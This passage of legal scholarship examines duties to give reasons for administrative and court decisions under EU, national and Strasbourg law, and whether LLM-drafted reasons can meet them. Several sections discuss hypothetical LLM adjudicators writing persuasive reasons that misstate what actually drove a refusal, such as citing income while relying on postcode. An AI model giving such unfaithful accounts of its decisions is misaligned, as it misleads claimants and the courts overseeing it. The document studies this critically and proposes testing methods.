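National laws in Europe differ in how strictly they require authorities to give the real reasons for a decision. In *Case 2*, Zußner, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse one hypothetical under eleven legal systems. A Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program advises against it, and the authority refuses, saying only that a licence "would be contrary to the public interest". The contributors expect a court applying EU law to annul the refusal and to reject any reasons supplied during the lawsuit, because she needed them earlier to decide whether to sue. A Dutch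 court might annul the refusal but leave its effects in place if the authority produced proper reasons in time, in which case Ms Tramp would still have no licence.

German law lets an authority supply missing reasons after a decision, but only the considerations it actually had when it decided. According to the German contribution to *Case 2*, an authority whose algorithm refused a licence would therefore have to find out why and tell the court. If the system was too opaque for that, the court would forbid the authority to use it for the new decision. This remains hypothetical, since German law does not yet allow fully automated decisions that involve discretion.

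### English law and its exceptions

The English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require officials to give them, and the courts also require them where withholding them would be unfair. *Doody* (1993) concerned four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary decided how long each would serve as punishment before release could be considered. He took the judges' advice but did not tell the prisoners what it was or why he departed from it. The House of Lords held that he must tell them both. Lord Mustill reasoned that a person can seldom argue his case usefully without knowing what counts against him, and that a prisoner who has no reasons cannot tell whether the decision is open to challenge.

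Where a duty to give reasons exists, the standard is modest. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning inspector had let Mrs Porter, a Romany woman in poor health, keep her mobile home on protected land. The council complained that he had not properly explained how he weighed her years of unlawful occupation, but it lost in the House of Lords. Lord Brown, speaking for the court, said that reasons can be brief if they are intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. They must not leave substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, but a court will not readily infer an error from a gap in the reasons. The challenger must also show that the poor reasons caused real prejudice.

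Lord Brown's tolerance of gaps in reasons makes sense for an inspector who has read the file and knows planning law, because an inspector who leaves a step out of the written reasons has probably still taken it. A court has much less ground to assume this about an LLM's draft, and if it reads the draft as generously, it may credit the draft with analysis that nobody carried out.

English courts are stricter about timing. In *Ermakov* (1996), a man who had left Greece with his family applied to Westminster council for housing and said that relatives had harassed them there. The council's refusal letter said it was not satisfied about the harassment. After the man sued, the responsible officer swore that he had accepted the story and that his real reason for refusing was that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home anyway. The Court of Appeal held the council to the reason in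 its letter, because later evidence may clarify a stated reason but not replace it.

### Canada, where courts review the reasons themselves

Canadian courts do not separate the two questions as the EU courts do. Their approach began with *Baker* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican domestic worker who had lived in Canada illegally for years and had four children there, asked on humanitarian grounds to apply for residence without leaving the country. The immigration department refused without explanation. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent a junior officer's notes, in which the officer complained, partly in capital letters, about the number of her children and the burden she would place on the welfare system. The Supreme Court held that fairness required written reasons for a decision this important, and accepted the notes as those reasons. It then set the refusal aside because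 the notes gave an impression of bias and showed too little concern for the children.

Baker won because the department had sent her something close to the reasons it had acted on. If the junior officer had pasted his notes into an LLM and asked for a decision letter, the letter would probably have left out the capitals and the remarks about her children. It would have been more courteous and more thorough, but the department would still have refused her, and the refusal would have been much harder to overturn.

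*Vavilov* (2019) made written reasons central to Canadian judicial review. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees. The Supreme Court ruled for him because the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only families with diplomatic immunity. The Court explained that where the law requires reasons, a decision must be justified by the reasons given, not merely justifiable. Judges check that the reasoning is coherent, fits the law and the evidence, and addresses the parties' main arguments. They generally may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying better reasons of their own.

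Under this approach Kémy Adé would have a strong case against the refusal, whether a person or a model invented the control circuits, because a reason that misdescribes her job cannot justify the refusal. But good drafting also does more to help a decision survive review under *Vavilov* than under the English standard. A model can write an answer to each of an applicant's arguments, and an official can sign the result without having thought about any of them.

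### Whether machine-written reasons can discharge the duty

In a lecture described in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), Melanie Fink argued that duties to give reasons protect against the known flaws of human decision-makers. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), Fink and Finck asked whether the EU duty still works when EU bodies rely on AI. They found the duty a useful starting point that leaves several matters unclear, and thought that neither data-protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps.

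Scholars disagree about how much automation changes the basic requirements of good administration. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) hold that they stay the same whatever the technology. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares national laws and concludes that automation profoundly transforms these requirements. Both can be right, because the duty to state reasons is worded as before, but a well-written statement is no longer much evidence that an official thought about the case.

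Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, argues that a machine should meet the existing standard for reasons given by human officials, "no more, no less", a position he developed with co-authors. The law does not require an official to describe how her brain reached a decision, so in his view it should not require an account of a program's mathematics either. He argues that people are protected by being able to challenge a decision against its legal basis. He notes that a typical refusal of a social benefit consists of standard text about the rules, a line saying that the applicant did not meet them, and instructions for appealing.

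Slosser proposes checking machine-drafted decisions with an administrative version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In Slosser's version, a caseworker and a machine each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official finalizes the more convincing draft without knowing which is which, and the result goes back into the machine's training data.

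Brain activity is a poor comparison, though. Courts ask whether an official refused a licence because of a grudge or the applicant's race, and they do so without examining her brain. Testers can ask the equivalent question of a model by checking whether a different surname on the file would change the outcome, without analysing the model's mathematics. The existing standard for human officials is also higher than Slosser acknowledges. German law requires the authority to state its actual considerations, and Danish law, which he and his co-authors take as their starting point, requires a truthful explanation.

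Another problem with his test is that it trains the machine on whichever draft is more convincing, which would make the machine more persuasive without making its reasons more faithful. It also saves no labour, since a person still drafts every case. The test would be more useful on a random sample of cases, where the agency could compare outcomes as well as prose and check, for instance, whether the machine refused more applicants from one district than the caseworkers did.

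Slosser limits his argument to routine written cases with many precedents, and concedes that it could lock in explanations as thin as today's. Within those limits, the argument is strongest where the stated ground is easy to check and leaves the decision-maker no discretion. If the law requires a medical certificate and the applicant sent none, she can verify the reason and supply the certificate. Anything else that influenced the model made no difference, because the law required a refusal.

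Where officials have a choice, much depends on whether an official can adopt a machine's reasons as her own. One argument is that she can, if she studies the file, tests the LLM's draft and agrees with it, and that the decision is then hers even though the software helped her reach it faster. On this view, she need not explain how the model works, just as a minister need not explain how a civil servant came to write a memo. On the same view, if an agency issues the draft with no meaningful human involvement, the draft's reasons cannot satisfy the duty, because they do not show what drove the outcome.

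This seems right only for an official who would have rejected a bad draft. People tend to trust computer output too much, and persuasive reasons may make that worse. An agency can measure the problem by secretly giving its officials some drafts with deliberate errors or reversed outcomes and counting how many they sign. Without a test like this, a claim that officials adopted the reasons is hard to believe. In the humanities-grants case, the government could not name one ChatGPT rationale that Fox had read and overruled.

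Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, would bar LLMs from writing such reasons. They imagine a system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score may depend on thousands of interacting exceptions that nobody can put into words, so an agency will be tempted to have an LLM write an explanation afterwards. They object that LLMs make things up and reproduce bias, and that good drafting tools remove the struggle to write an opinion, during which a judge may realize that she is wrong. Even if developers fixed the errors and the bias, they argue, the explanation would still be inauthentic because it would not report what led to the decision.

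That last objection is decisive against the system they describe. One program produces the score and another writes the reasons without information about how the first reached it, so the reasons could be faithful only by chance, even if the second program were more capable. Their broader argument, that an LLM merely predicts the next word, resembles Orbea and Froude's. It is a less convincing ground for excluding every draft, since it would rule out even an accurate one that a diligent official had checked line by line.

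Pasquale and Malgieri would allow scoring only to grant benefits quickly in urgent and obvious cases, never to refuse a plausible claim. They cite a study of 1,041,383 applicants for US disability insurance, of whom 36% succeeded at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were owed. They think an agency can skip written reasons for these grants because a few mistaken awards cost the public little. That argument is persuasive for disability benefits but not for every favourable decision. The firms in *Sytraval* were complaining about a decision in a competitor's favour, and without reasons they could not have contested it.

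*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) moves from the text of a ruling to the person who signs it. Nevada plans to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee will review each draft and sign it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy, which gives a busy referee a good reason to agree. A court generally cannot replace her view of the facts with its own, so a factual mistake she misses may be permanent.

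Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences, provided that people can appeal to a human. For most other decisions he wants a person to do the thinking, and he cites an Australian case in support. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to consider public submissions about an Aboriginal site before deciding whether to protect it, but the minister relied on a summary. The court held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them. An LLM's summary would presumably be no better. The duty concerns what an official does before deciding, so well-written reasons cannot satisfy it.

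Claimants can prove that an official did not properly consider a case, but it is hard. In *Carrascalao* (2017), Australia's immigration minister had more than 700 pages of papers before him and at most 43 minutes to decide two visa cases. The court held that he could not have given them proper consideration. Drafting software could make such proof easier if it records when a referee opened a draft and when she signed it. That record would be less useful to a Nevada claimant, because the US Supreme Court's 1941 *Morgan* decision discourages courts from asking the deciding officer whether she considered the evidence, even though the Court had held in 1936, in the same dispute, that she must.

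## Rights to an explanation of automated decisions

Applicants who suspect that an official only signed a decision written by a machine can also use European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018, regulates automated decisions directly and lets people ask how the automation worked. Its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process someone's personal data.

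### What the GDPR provides

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision about a person if it is necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it and protects her interests. A state that wanted an AI adjudicator to decide benefit claims alone would normally need to pass a law. In every case she must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) sets tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

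The right to an explanation comes from Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that makes automated decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from them, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Controllers usually give this information before any decision, so it can only be general. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to the same information on request, even after a decision has gone against her. For years scholars disagreed about whether this entitled her to an explanation of her own case or only of the system. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in recital 71 of its preamble, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

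These rights belong to individuals and concern their personal data. A company that loses a dispute before an AI adjudicator cannot use them, and neither can a citizen who objects to an AI's general interpretation of a founding text.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Most AI adjudicators now in use leave the last step to a person, which seems to take them outside Article 22. The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on the same point. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

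If that was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would owe her none because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding*, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to contract with the person. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this finding.

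DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023) reports that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner quickly compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others. The comparison fits a tool like the one planned for Nevada's unemployment appeals. If referees in an EU country signed nearly every draft from such a tool, a claimant could argue that the draft was the decision. The agency would reply that it controlled the software and could explain it, so the gap that worried the Court did not exist. It might also say that its referees signed because the drafts were good. A high rate of agreement is equally consistent with good drafts and careless signing, so a court would need other evidence, such as a test with planted errors.

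### The phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what a person can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The data-protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled for CK. The company had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

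CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court. The court noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information she had been given, but that the operator had concluded from the profile it received that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

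An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of the result in her case. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step meets that standard, because she could not use it to contest the decision. The controller can't plead that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile,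 it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. It also held that if the profile sent to the operator differed from the one shown to CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the one sent to the operator.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever an answer would reveal a trade secret. A controller that claims secrecy must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court. That independent body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, so CK might never read the formula.

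### What "actually applied" would require of an LLM

Dun & Bradstreet's staff could presumably have looked up how its scoring worked, but nobody can look up the principles an LLM applied to a file. Suppose a national law lets an LLM decide housing allowance claims with no human involved. The LLM rejects a woman's claim and writes that her income is too irregular. She asks the agency for the procedure and principles actually applied.

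If the agency sends her the model's written reasons, but the model in fact relied on her postcode, the agency has described principles that the model did not apply. On a strict reading of the judgment, that is a breach no matter how well the reasons would justify the refusal. So read, the judgment requires reasons to be faithful, a requirement that courts have seldom enforced under Article 296 despite its similar wording. The agency could truthfully send the prompt, but that would show only what it told the model to do. Sending the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, would amount to sending the formula that the Court ruled out.

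The Court's own suggestion, to explain how different data would have led to a different result, is more promising. Testers can run the model many times on the claimant's file and on a copy with one fact changed, then compare how often it refuses each. If it refused her in 90 runs out of 100 on the real file, in 88 when they made her income regular, and in 15 when they changed her postcode, the agency would have to tell her about the postcode and admit that the letter was wrong.

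Changing a fact and rerunning the model can show that the fact mattered, but can hardly show that nothing else did. A credit profile uses a short list of data, while an LLM reads the whole file, so testers may overlook a fact that mattered, such as the postcode. A changed fact may also conflict with the rest of the file, for instance with a landlord's letter that still gives the old street, and the model may react to the conflict rather than to the fact itself. The agency also needs the exact version of the model that made the decision, which the vendor may have retired.

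The agency could argue for a looser reading, since the Court wants explanations short enough to understand, and any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. That seems right, and it would excuse omitting minor factors, but not the letter about irregular income, which replaced the main factor with a different one.

Enforcing even this looser version would be difficult. CK's case looked suspicious because the explanation contradicted the refusal, but an LLM that writes its reasons after the outcome will rarely contradict that outcome. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough to determine if the decision was really based on the information provided. The CJEU told the company to explain what it had actually applied, but did not give CK the means to check the answer herself. That leaves the checking largely to data-protection authorities, which can demand all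 the information they need from a controller. Because complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, the judgment seems to imply that an agency should not let the model decide alone if nobody can produce an honest explanation.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers people whom Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover because a human made the final decision. It applies when a "deployer", an organization that uses an AI system, bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

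In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. In Europe, a tool like Learned Hand's and an AI arbitrator would probably both fall under this point. Other points cover public benefits, asylum and visas. But Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only improve work a human has already finished. A vendor might rely on this exemption if judges decide first and use its software to draft afterwards.

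Article 86 covers more decisions than Article 22 but requires less. An official might satisfy it by accurately describing the AI's role and setting out the main elements of the decision as the AI drafted them, since the article does not expressly require those elements to be the ones that produced the outcome. The phrase "actually applied" comes from the GDPR case, and no court has yet extended it to the AI Act.

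It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. The official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its starting date is still 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the amendments leave other starting dates unchanged.

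However, the provision that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is in the postponed part. A claimant could answer that Article 86 requires only a system of a kind listed in Annex III. She could add that lawmakers postponed the other rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that explaining a decision requires neither. But Article 111(2) is a serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design afterwards, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Taken literally, this exempts every system courts use today. No court has ruled on how these provisions fit together.

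Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, among other changes, that controllers could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that lawmakers separated this proposal from the AI Act amendments, which had to pass before August. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised text, shows that the states were still negotiating the package on 21 May.

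### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally make significant decisions by automated means, and the old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data. Organizations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether a person signed. But ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, and under a generous definition a quick signature would be enough. People can still ask about the logic involved, though British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* but don't have to follow it.

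Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy from 2019, binds most federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so having an official sign off on a decision does not exempt the system. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. From the second level up, departments must give anyone refused a benefit or service a meaningful explanation, including the principal factors that led to the decision. Because "led to" refers to causes, this rule comes closer to requiring faithful reasons than anything in the British Act.

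However, the directive is a policy rather than a statute, so an applicant would usually have to challenge the decision itself under *Vavilov*. The directive might not have helped Kémy Adé. If the immigration department used software only to write up a refusal that an officer had already decided on, it could say that the software never assisted the officer's judgment.

### A true reason that doesn't help

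People often ask for an explanation because they want to know what to change before they apply again. In the housing-allowance example, a false reason led the claimant to try to fix the wrong thing. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses an example from American public housing to show that a true reason can do the same.

A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone is enough to exclude the family. When a researcher gave an LLM the rules and the application, the LLM correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

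Call each set of facts that is enough for a refusal a reason, and write the reasons as *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. Let *C* be the set of facts that the explanation mentions and the applicant could change. Changing them can reverse the refusal only if *C* includes at least one fact from every reason. Here *R*₁ is {assets} and *R*₂ is {home}. If the explanation mentions only assets, *C* contains no fact from *R*₂, so the family cannot reverse the refusal by changing its assets.

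Arunkumar V tested 20 LLMs on seven simplified rule systems for computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. On refusals that mostly had several independent reasons, the smallest models mentioned enough facts to make approval possible in 23% to 70% of cases, compared with 92% to 99% for the five strongest commercial models. When refusals had four or more reasons, the average for those five fell to 84%. This measure is generous because it counts an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it mentions would lead to approval. When three of the smaller models had to say exactly what the applicant should change, following their advice led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time.

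Checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped identify the unhelpful explanations. All the weaker models did better when told to name every rule that caused the refusal. One strong model's score fell from 97% to 58% when it wasn't given the rules, which is a concern for agencies that use an LLM to explain another program's decisions. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and its cases are artificial combinations of facts, so it doesn't show how often real applicants face several grounds for refusal at once.

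It does reveal a weakness in the CJEU's suggested test. If an agency changes one fact at a time, it will find that lower assets would have made no difference to this family, and that not owning a home would have made no difference either. Both findings are true, but together they wrongly suggest that neither fact was the problem. The agency has to change both at once. With ten facts, each present or absent, there are 45 pairs to try and 1,023 combinations in all. A program built on written rules can avoid this search by listing every ground that applied. An LLM adjudicator that weighs a file as a whole has no such list, so the agency would have to run the tests, several times each if the model's answers vary.

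## How much reasoning Article 6 of the European Convention requires of courts

A person who loses in court can also challenge the judgment's reasons under human-rights law. Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when they face a criminal charge or a dispute over their "civil rights and obligations". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, hears complaints that a state has broken the Convention.

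Article 6 doesn't mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights derives a duty to give them from the word "fair". In *Gondert v. Germany* (2025), it explained that reasons protect the parties from arbitrary rulings by letting them understand the decision. Reasons also show the parties that the deciding court has heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result. According to the European Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), reasons must also let a party make effective use of any right of appeal.

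The European Court of Human Rights does not treat decisions about whether a foreigner may enter or stay as civil disputes, so Article 6 would not have helped Kémy Adé even in Europe. An agency's decision need not meet Article 6 if the person can appeal to a court that can examine both the facts and the law. A state could therefore let an AI adjudicator decide benefit claims on its own and satisfy Article 6 through the appeal.

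### The standard, case by case

In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), a dairy farmer contesting his milk quota complained that a tribunal had not properly addressed his arguments. The Strasbourg court held that Article 6 requires courts to give reasons but not to answer every argument in detail.

Courts must reply specifically to an argument that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sought to evict the tenant of a Madrid bar for installing gaming machines without consent. According to Inimõiguste giid, an Estonian guide to human rights, the tenant said the machines had been there for almost 28 years, while the landlord had only 15 years to sue. A Spanish court ended the lease without mentioning the time limit, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6.

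The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result that day in *Hiro Balani v. Spain*, where the Spanish Supreme Court had ignored a trader's argument that her trade mark was older than her opponent's. Spain's Constitutional Court had seen no problem with this, reasoning that courts had to answer the parties' claims but not all their arguments.

Appeal courts can give less reasoning than lower courts. Under *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), they may dismiss an appeal by simply endorsing the lower court's reasons. But under *Helle v. Finland* (1997), a court that gives sparse reasons must still have addressed the essential issues. In *Hansen v. Norway* (2014), an appeal court refused to hear a case and merely repeated the statutory phrase that the appeal clearly would not succeed. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the appeal court had power to reconsider facts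 as well as law. It lets supreme courts reject hopeless appeals on points of law by citing the relevant provision, much as American appeal courts use summary orders.

Courts must also give their reasons early enough for a defendant to use them in an appeal. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a military appeal court convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal but received the court's full reasons weeks later. The higher court then rejected his appeal as too vague, and the European Court of Human Rights held that he had not had a fair chance to prepare it.

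Juries are the main exception to the duty to give reasons. A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a former deputy prime minister, and he received a 20-year sentence. The jurors gave no reasons and only answered 32 questions about eight defendants. Four of the questions concerned Taxquet, and they did not identify what he had done. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Strasbourg court accepted that jurors need not explain their verdict, but held that the accused and the public must still be able to understand it. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can make up for missing reasons, but Belgium had not provided enough of these safeguards.

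*Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (No. 2)* (2017) sets the threshold at which faulty reasons breach Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights had found a woman's trial unfair, but Portugal's Supreme Court refused to reopen her conviction. She argued that the Supreme Court had misread the European Court's judgment. The European Court found no violation, by nine votes to eight. It held that a decision is arbitrary only if it gives no reasons or if its reasons contain a manifest error of fact or law that results in a "denial of justice".

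The most detailed requirements concern questions of EU law. A national court of last instance must refer such a question to the Court of Justice unless the question is irrelevant, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is obvious. Lawyers call these exceptions the CILFIT criteria, after a 1982 case. In *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014), Italy's highest civil court ignored a request for a referral from a Tunisian worker who had been denied a family allowance. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6, as it later did in cases against France and Greece. *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026), published by the same court, also lists cases that failed because the applicant's request for a referral was too general to need an answer.

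Heinz-Günter Gondert, a retired law firm partner, claimed at least £552,000 in pension payments that slightly younger partners would receive. He drafted four specific questions for Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German court replied that it had "also examined" whether it had to refer the matter. The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that the questions were irrelevant, but the judges found no trace of that reason in the German decision. They held that the German court should at least have named the criterion it applied. They awarded Gondert €3,000 and some of his costs, but not the lost pension, because they saw no causal link between that loss and the missing reason.

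The Court of Justice of the European Union now takes a similar position. In *Case C-767/23* (2026), a Dutch court had proposed to dismiss an immigration appeal with a standard formula that included the words "There is no need to give further reasons". According to MLex's *National courts must provide reason when refusing to request preliminary ruling* (2026), the Court ruled that courts of last instance must always give reasons for not requesting a preliminary ruling, which means identifying one of the three exceptions to the duty to refer.

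### Six questions for an invented judgment

A lawyer could reduce these cases to six questions:

1. Did the parties receive the grounds clearly enough, and early enough, to appeal?
2. Does the judgment answer every argument that would have changed the result if it were right?
3. If an appeal court adopted the lower court's reasons, did one of the two courts deal with the essential issues?
4. If a court of last instance refused a properly argued request to refer a question of EU law, did it name the exception it relied on?
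5. If a jury gave no reasons, do the directions and questions make its verdict understandable?
6. Are the reasons free of errors so obvious that they deny justice?

Suppose a country lets an LLM decide small claims. A photographer took pictures of a hotel on 20 March 2022, sent her invoice on 3 May 2022, and sued for €2,400 on 10 April 2025. The hotel replies that she missed the three-year time limit, that she delivered the pictures a week late, and that her invoice gives its old address. The LLM writes:

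> The claimant took the pictures and the hotel used them. The hotel has not shown that late delivery caused it any loss. It must pay €2,400.

This fails the second question. If the three years began when she took the pictures, she sued three weeks too late, so the hotel's argument needed an answer. The point about the wrong address needs no answer because it doesn't affect the outcome. If an appeal court, human or machine, wrote only that it agreed, the case would fail the third question too.

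An engineer can fix this by instructing the model to answer every argument. The revised judgment adds, "The claim is in time because the three years ran from the invoice." It now meets the Article 6 duty to give reasons, even if national law starts the period on the day of the work. A national appeal court could correct that mistake, but the Strasbourg court generally would not, because an ordinary error of law is not a denial of justice. It might intervene if the error were obvious, such as a statement that less than three years separate March 2022 from April 2025.

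The six questions also cannot detect when a stated reason did not decide the case. Suppose testers rerun the file with a locally owned hotel instead of a foreign chain, and in most runs the model accepts the same time-limit defence. The sentence about the invoice then did not decide the case. The foreign chain would have a strong complaint of bias, but it could make that complaint only with the test results, and nothing in the judgment would give it reason to look for them.

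### What an answer shows about the decision

The Strasbourg court cares whether judges actually consider an argument. In *Ruiz Torija*, it objected that the Spanish court had not mentioned the time-limit argument, so nobody could tell whether it had overlooked the argument or rejected it. In *Helle*, it asked whether the domestic court "did in fact address" the issues. But the evidence is nearly always the text of the judgment. That is reasonable with a human judge, because someone who has written a careful paragraph about a time limit has probably thought about it and might have changed her mind. An LLM told to answer every argument will write the paragraph whether or not the argument could have affected the outcome, so it meets the standard even if its answers played no part in the decision.

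Under *Gondert*, a court's reasons can be very short. The German court's bare statement that it had examined the question was not enough, but naming one of the three exceptions to the duty to refer would have been. A model can pick an exception and add a plausible sentence to support it. In *How Swedish Courts Give Reasons when Deciding not to Refer* (2026), Nilsson studied 668 decisions not to refer and found both commendable and questionable practices. Nilsson argues elsewhere that how much reasoning a court owes depends on how diligently the party made the request. Litigants can now use LLMs to produce diligent-looking requests for almost nothing, which will probably push overworked courts towards using LLMs to answer them.

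One could object that Article 6 has never guaranteed more than this from human judges. A judge may also settle on a result first and find answers afterwards, and the Strasbourg court does not investigate her thought process. The losing party still gets something to appeal against, as the hotel does once the model's judgment adopts the invoice date. This objection supports the rule as an aid to appeals but does little to defend it as protection against arbitrary decisions, because the hotel can understand every sentence of the judgment and still not know why it lost.

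*Taxquet* offers a partial solution. A government probably could not use it to defend AI rulings without reasons, since the Strasbourg court was respecting a long tradition of citizens taking part in justice, and software isn't part of that tradition. But the safeguard of precise questions would work well with AI. A court could remove the parties' names and have one copy of the model decide only when the three-year time limit began, have other copies decide the remaining issues, and then combine the answers using a fixed rule. The answer about the time limit would actually determine the outcome, although the court still wouldn't know why the model gave it. This would work less well for disputes that depend on an overall judgment, such as where a child should live.

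### An independent tribunal established by law

Article 6 also regulates who decides, and good reasons do not make up for a defect there. In Van de Hurk, the Strasbourg court rejected the applicant's complaint about reasons but still ruled in his favour, because Dutch law let the government override the tribunal's rulings. The government had never used this power against the tribunal. The court held that a body is not a tribunal under Article 6 if a non-judicial authority can change its decisions to a party's disadvantage.

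The European Court of Human Rights assesses a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. An AI adjudicator would do badly on these criteria if a justice ministry could edit its instructions or replace it after an unwelcome ruling. No minister has that much control over a judge with secure tenure. A state could reduce the ministry's influence by fixing the model and its instructions in legislation and giving an independent body control of updates.

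Article 6 does not expressly require a tribunal to consist of people. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), about judges whom a minister had appointed in breach of the selection rules, the Strasbourg court said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. A government could argue that a model passes tests of competence, but it would have more trouble showing that the model has moral integrity.

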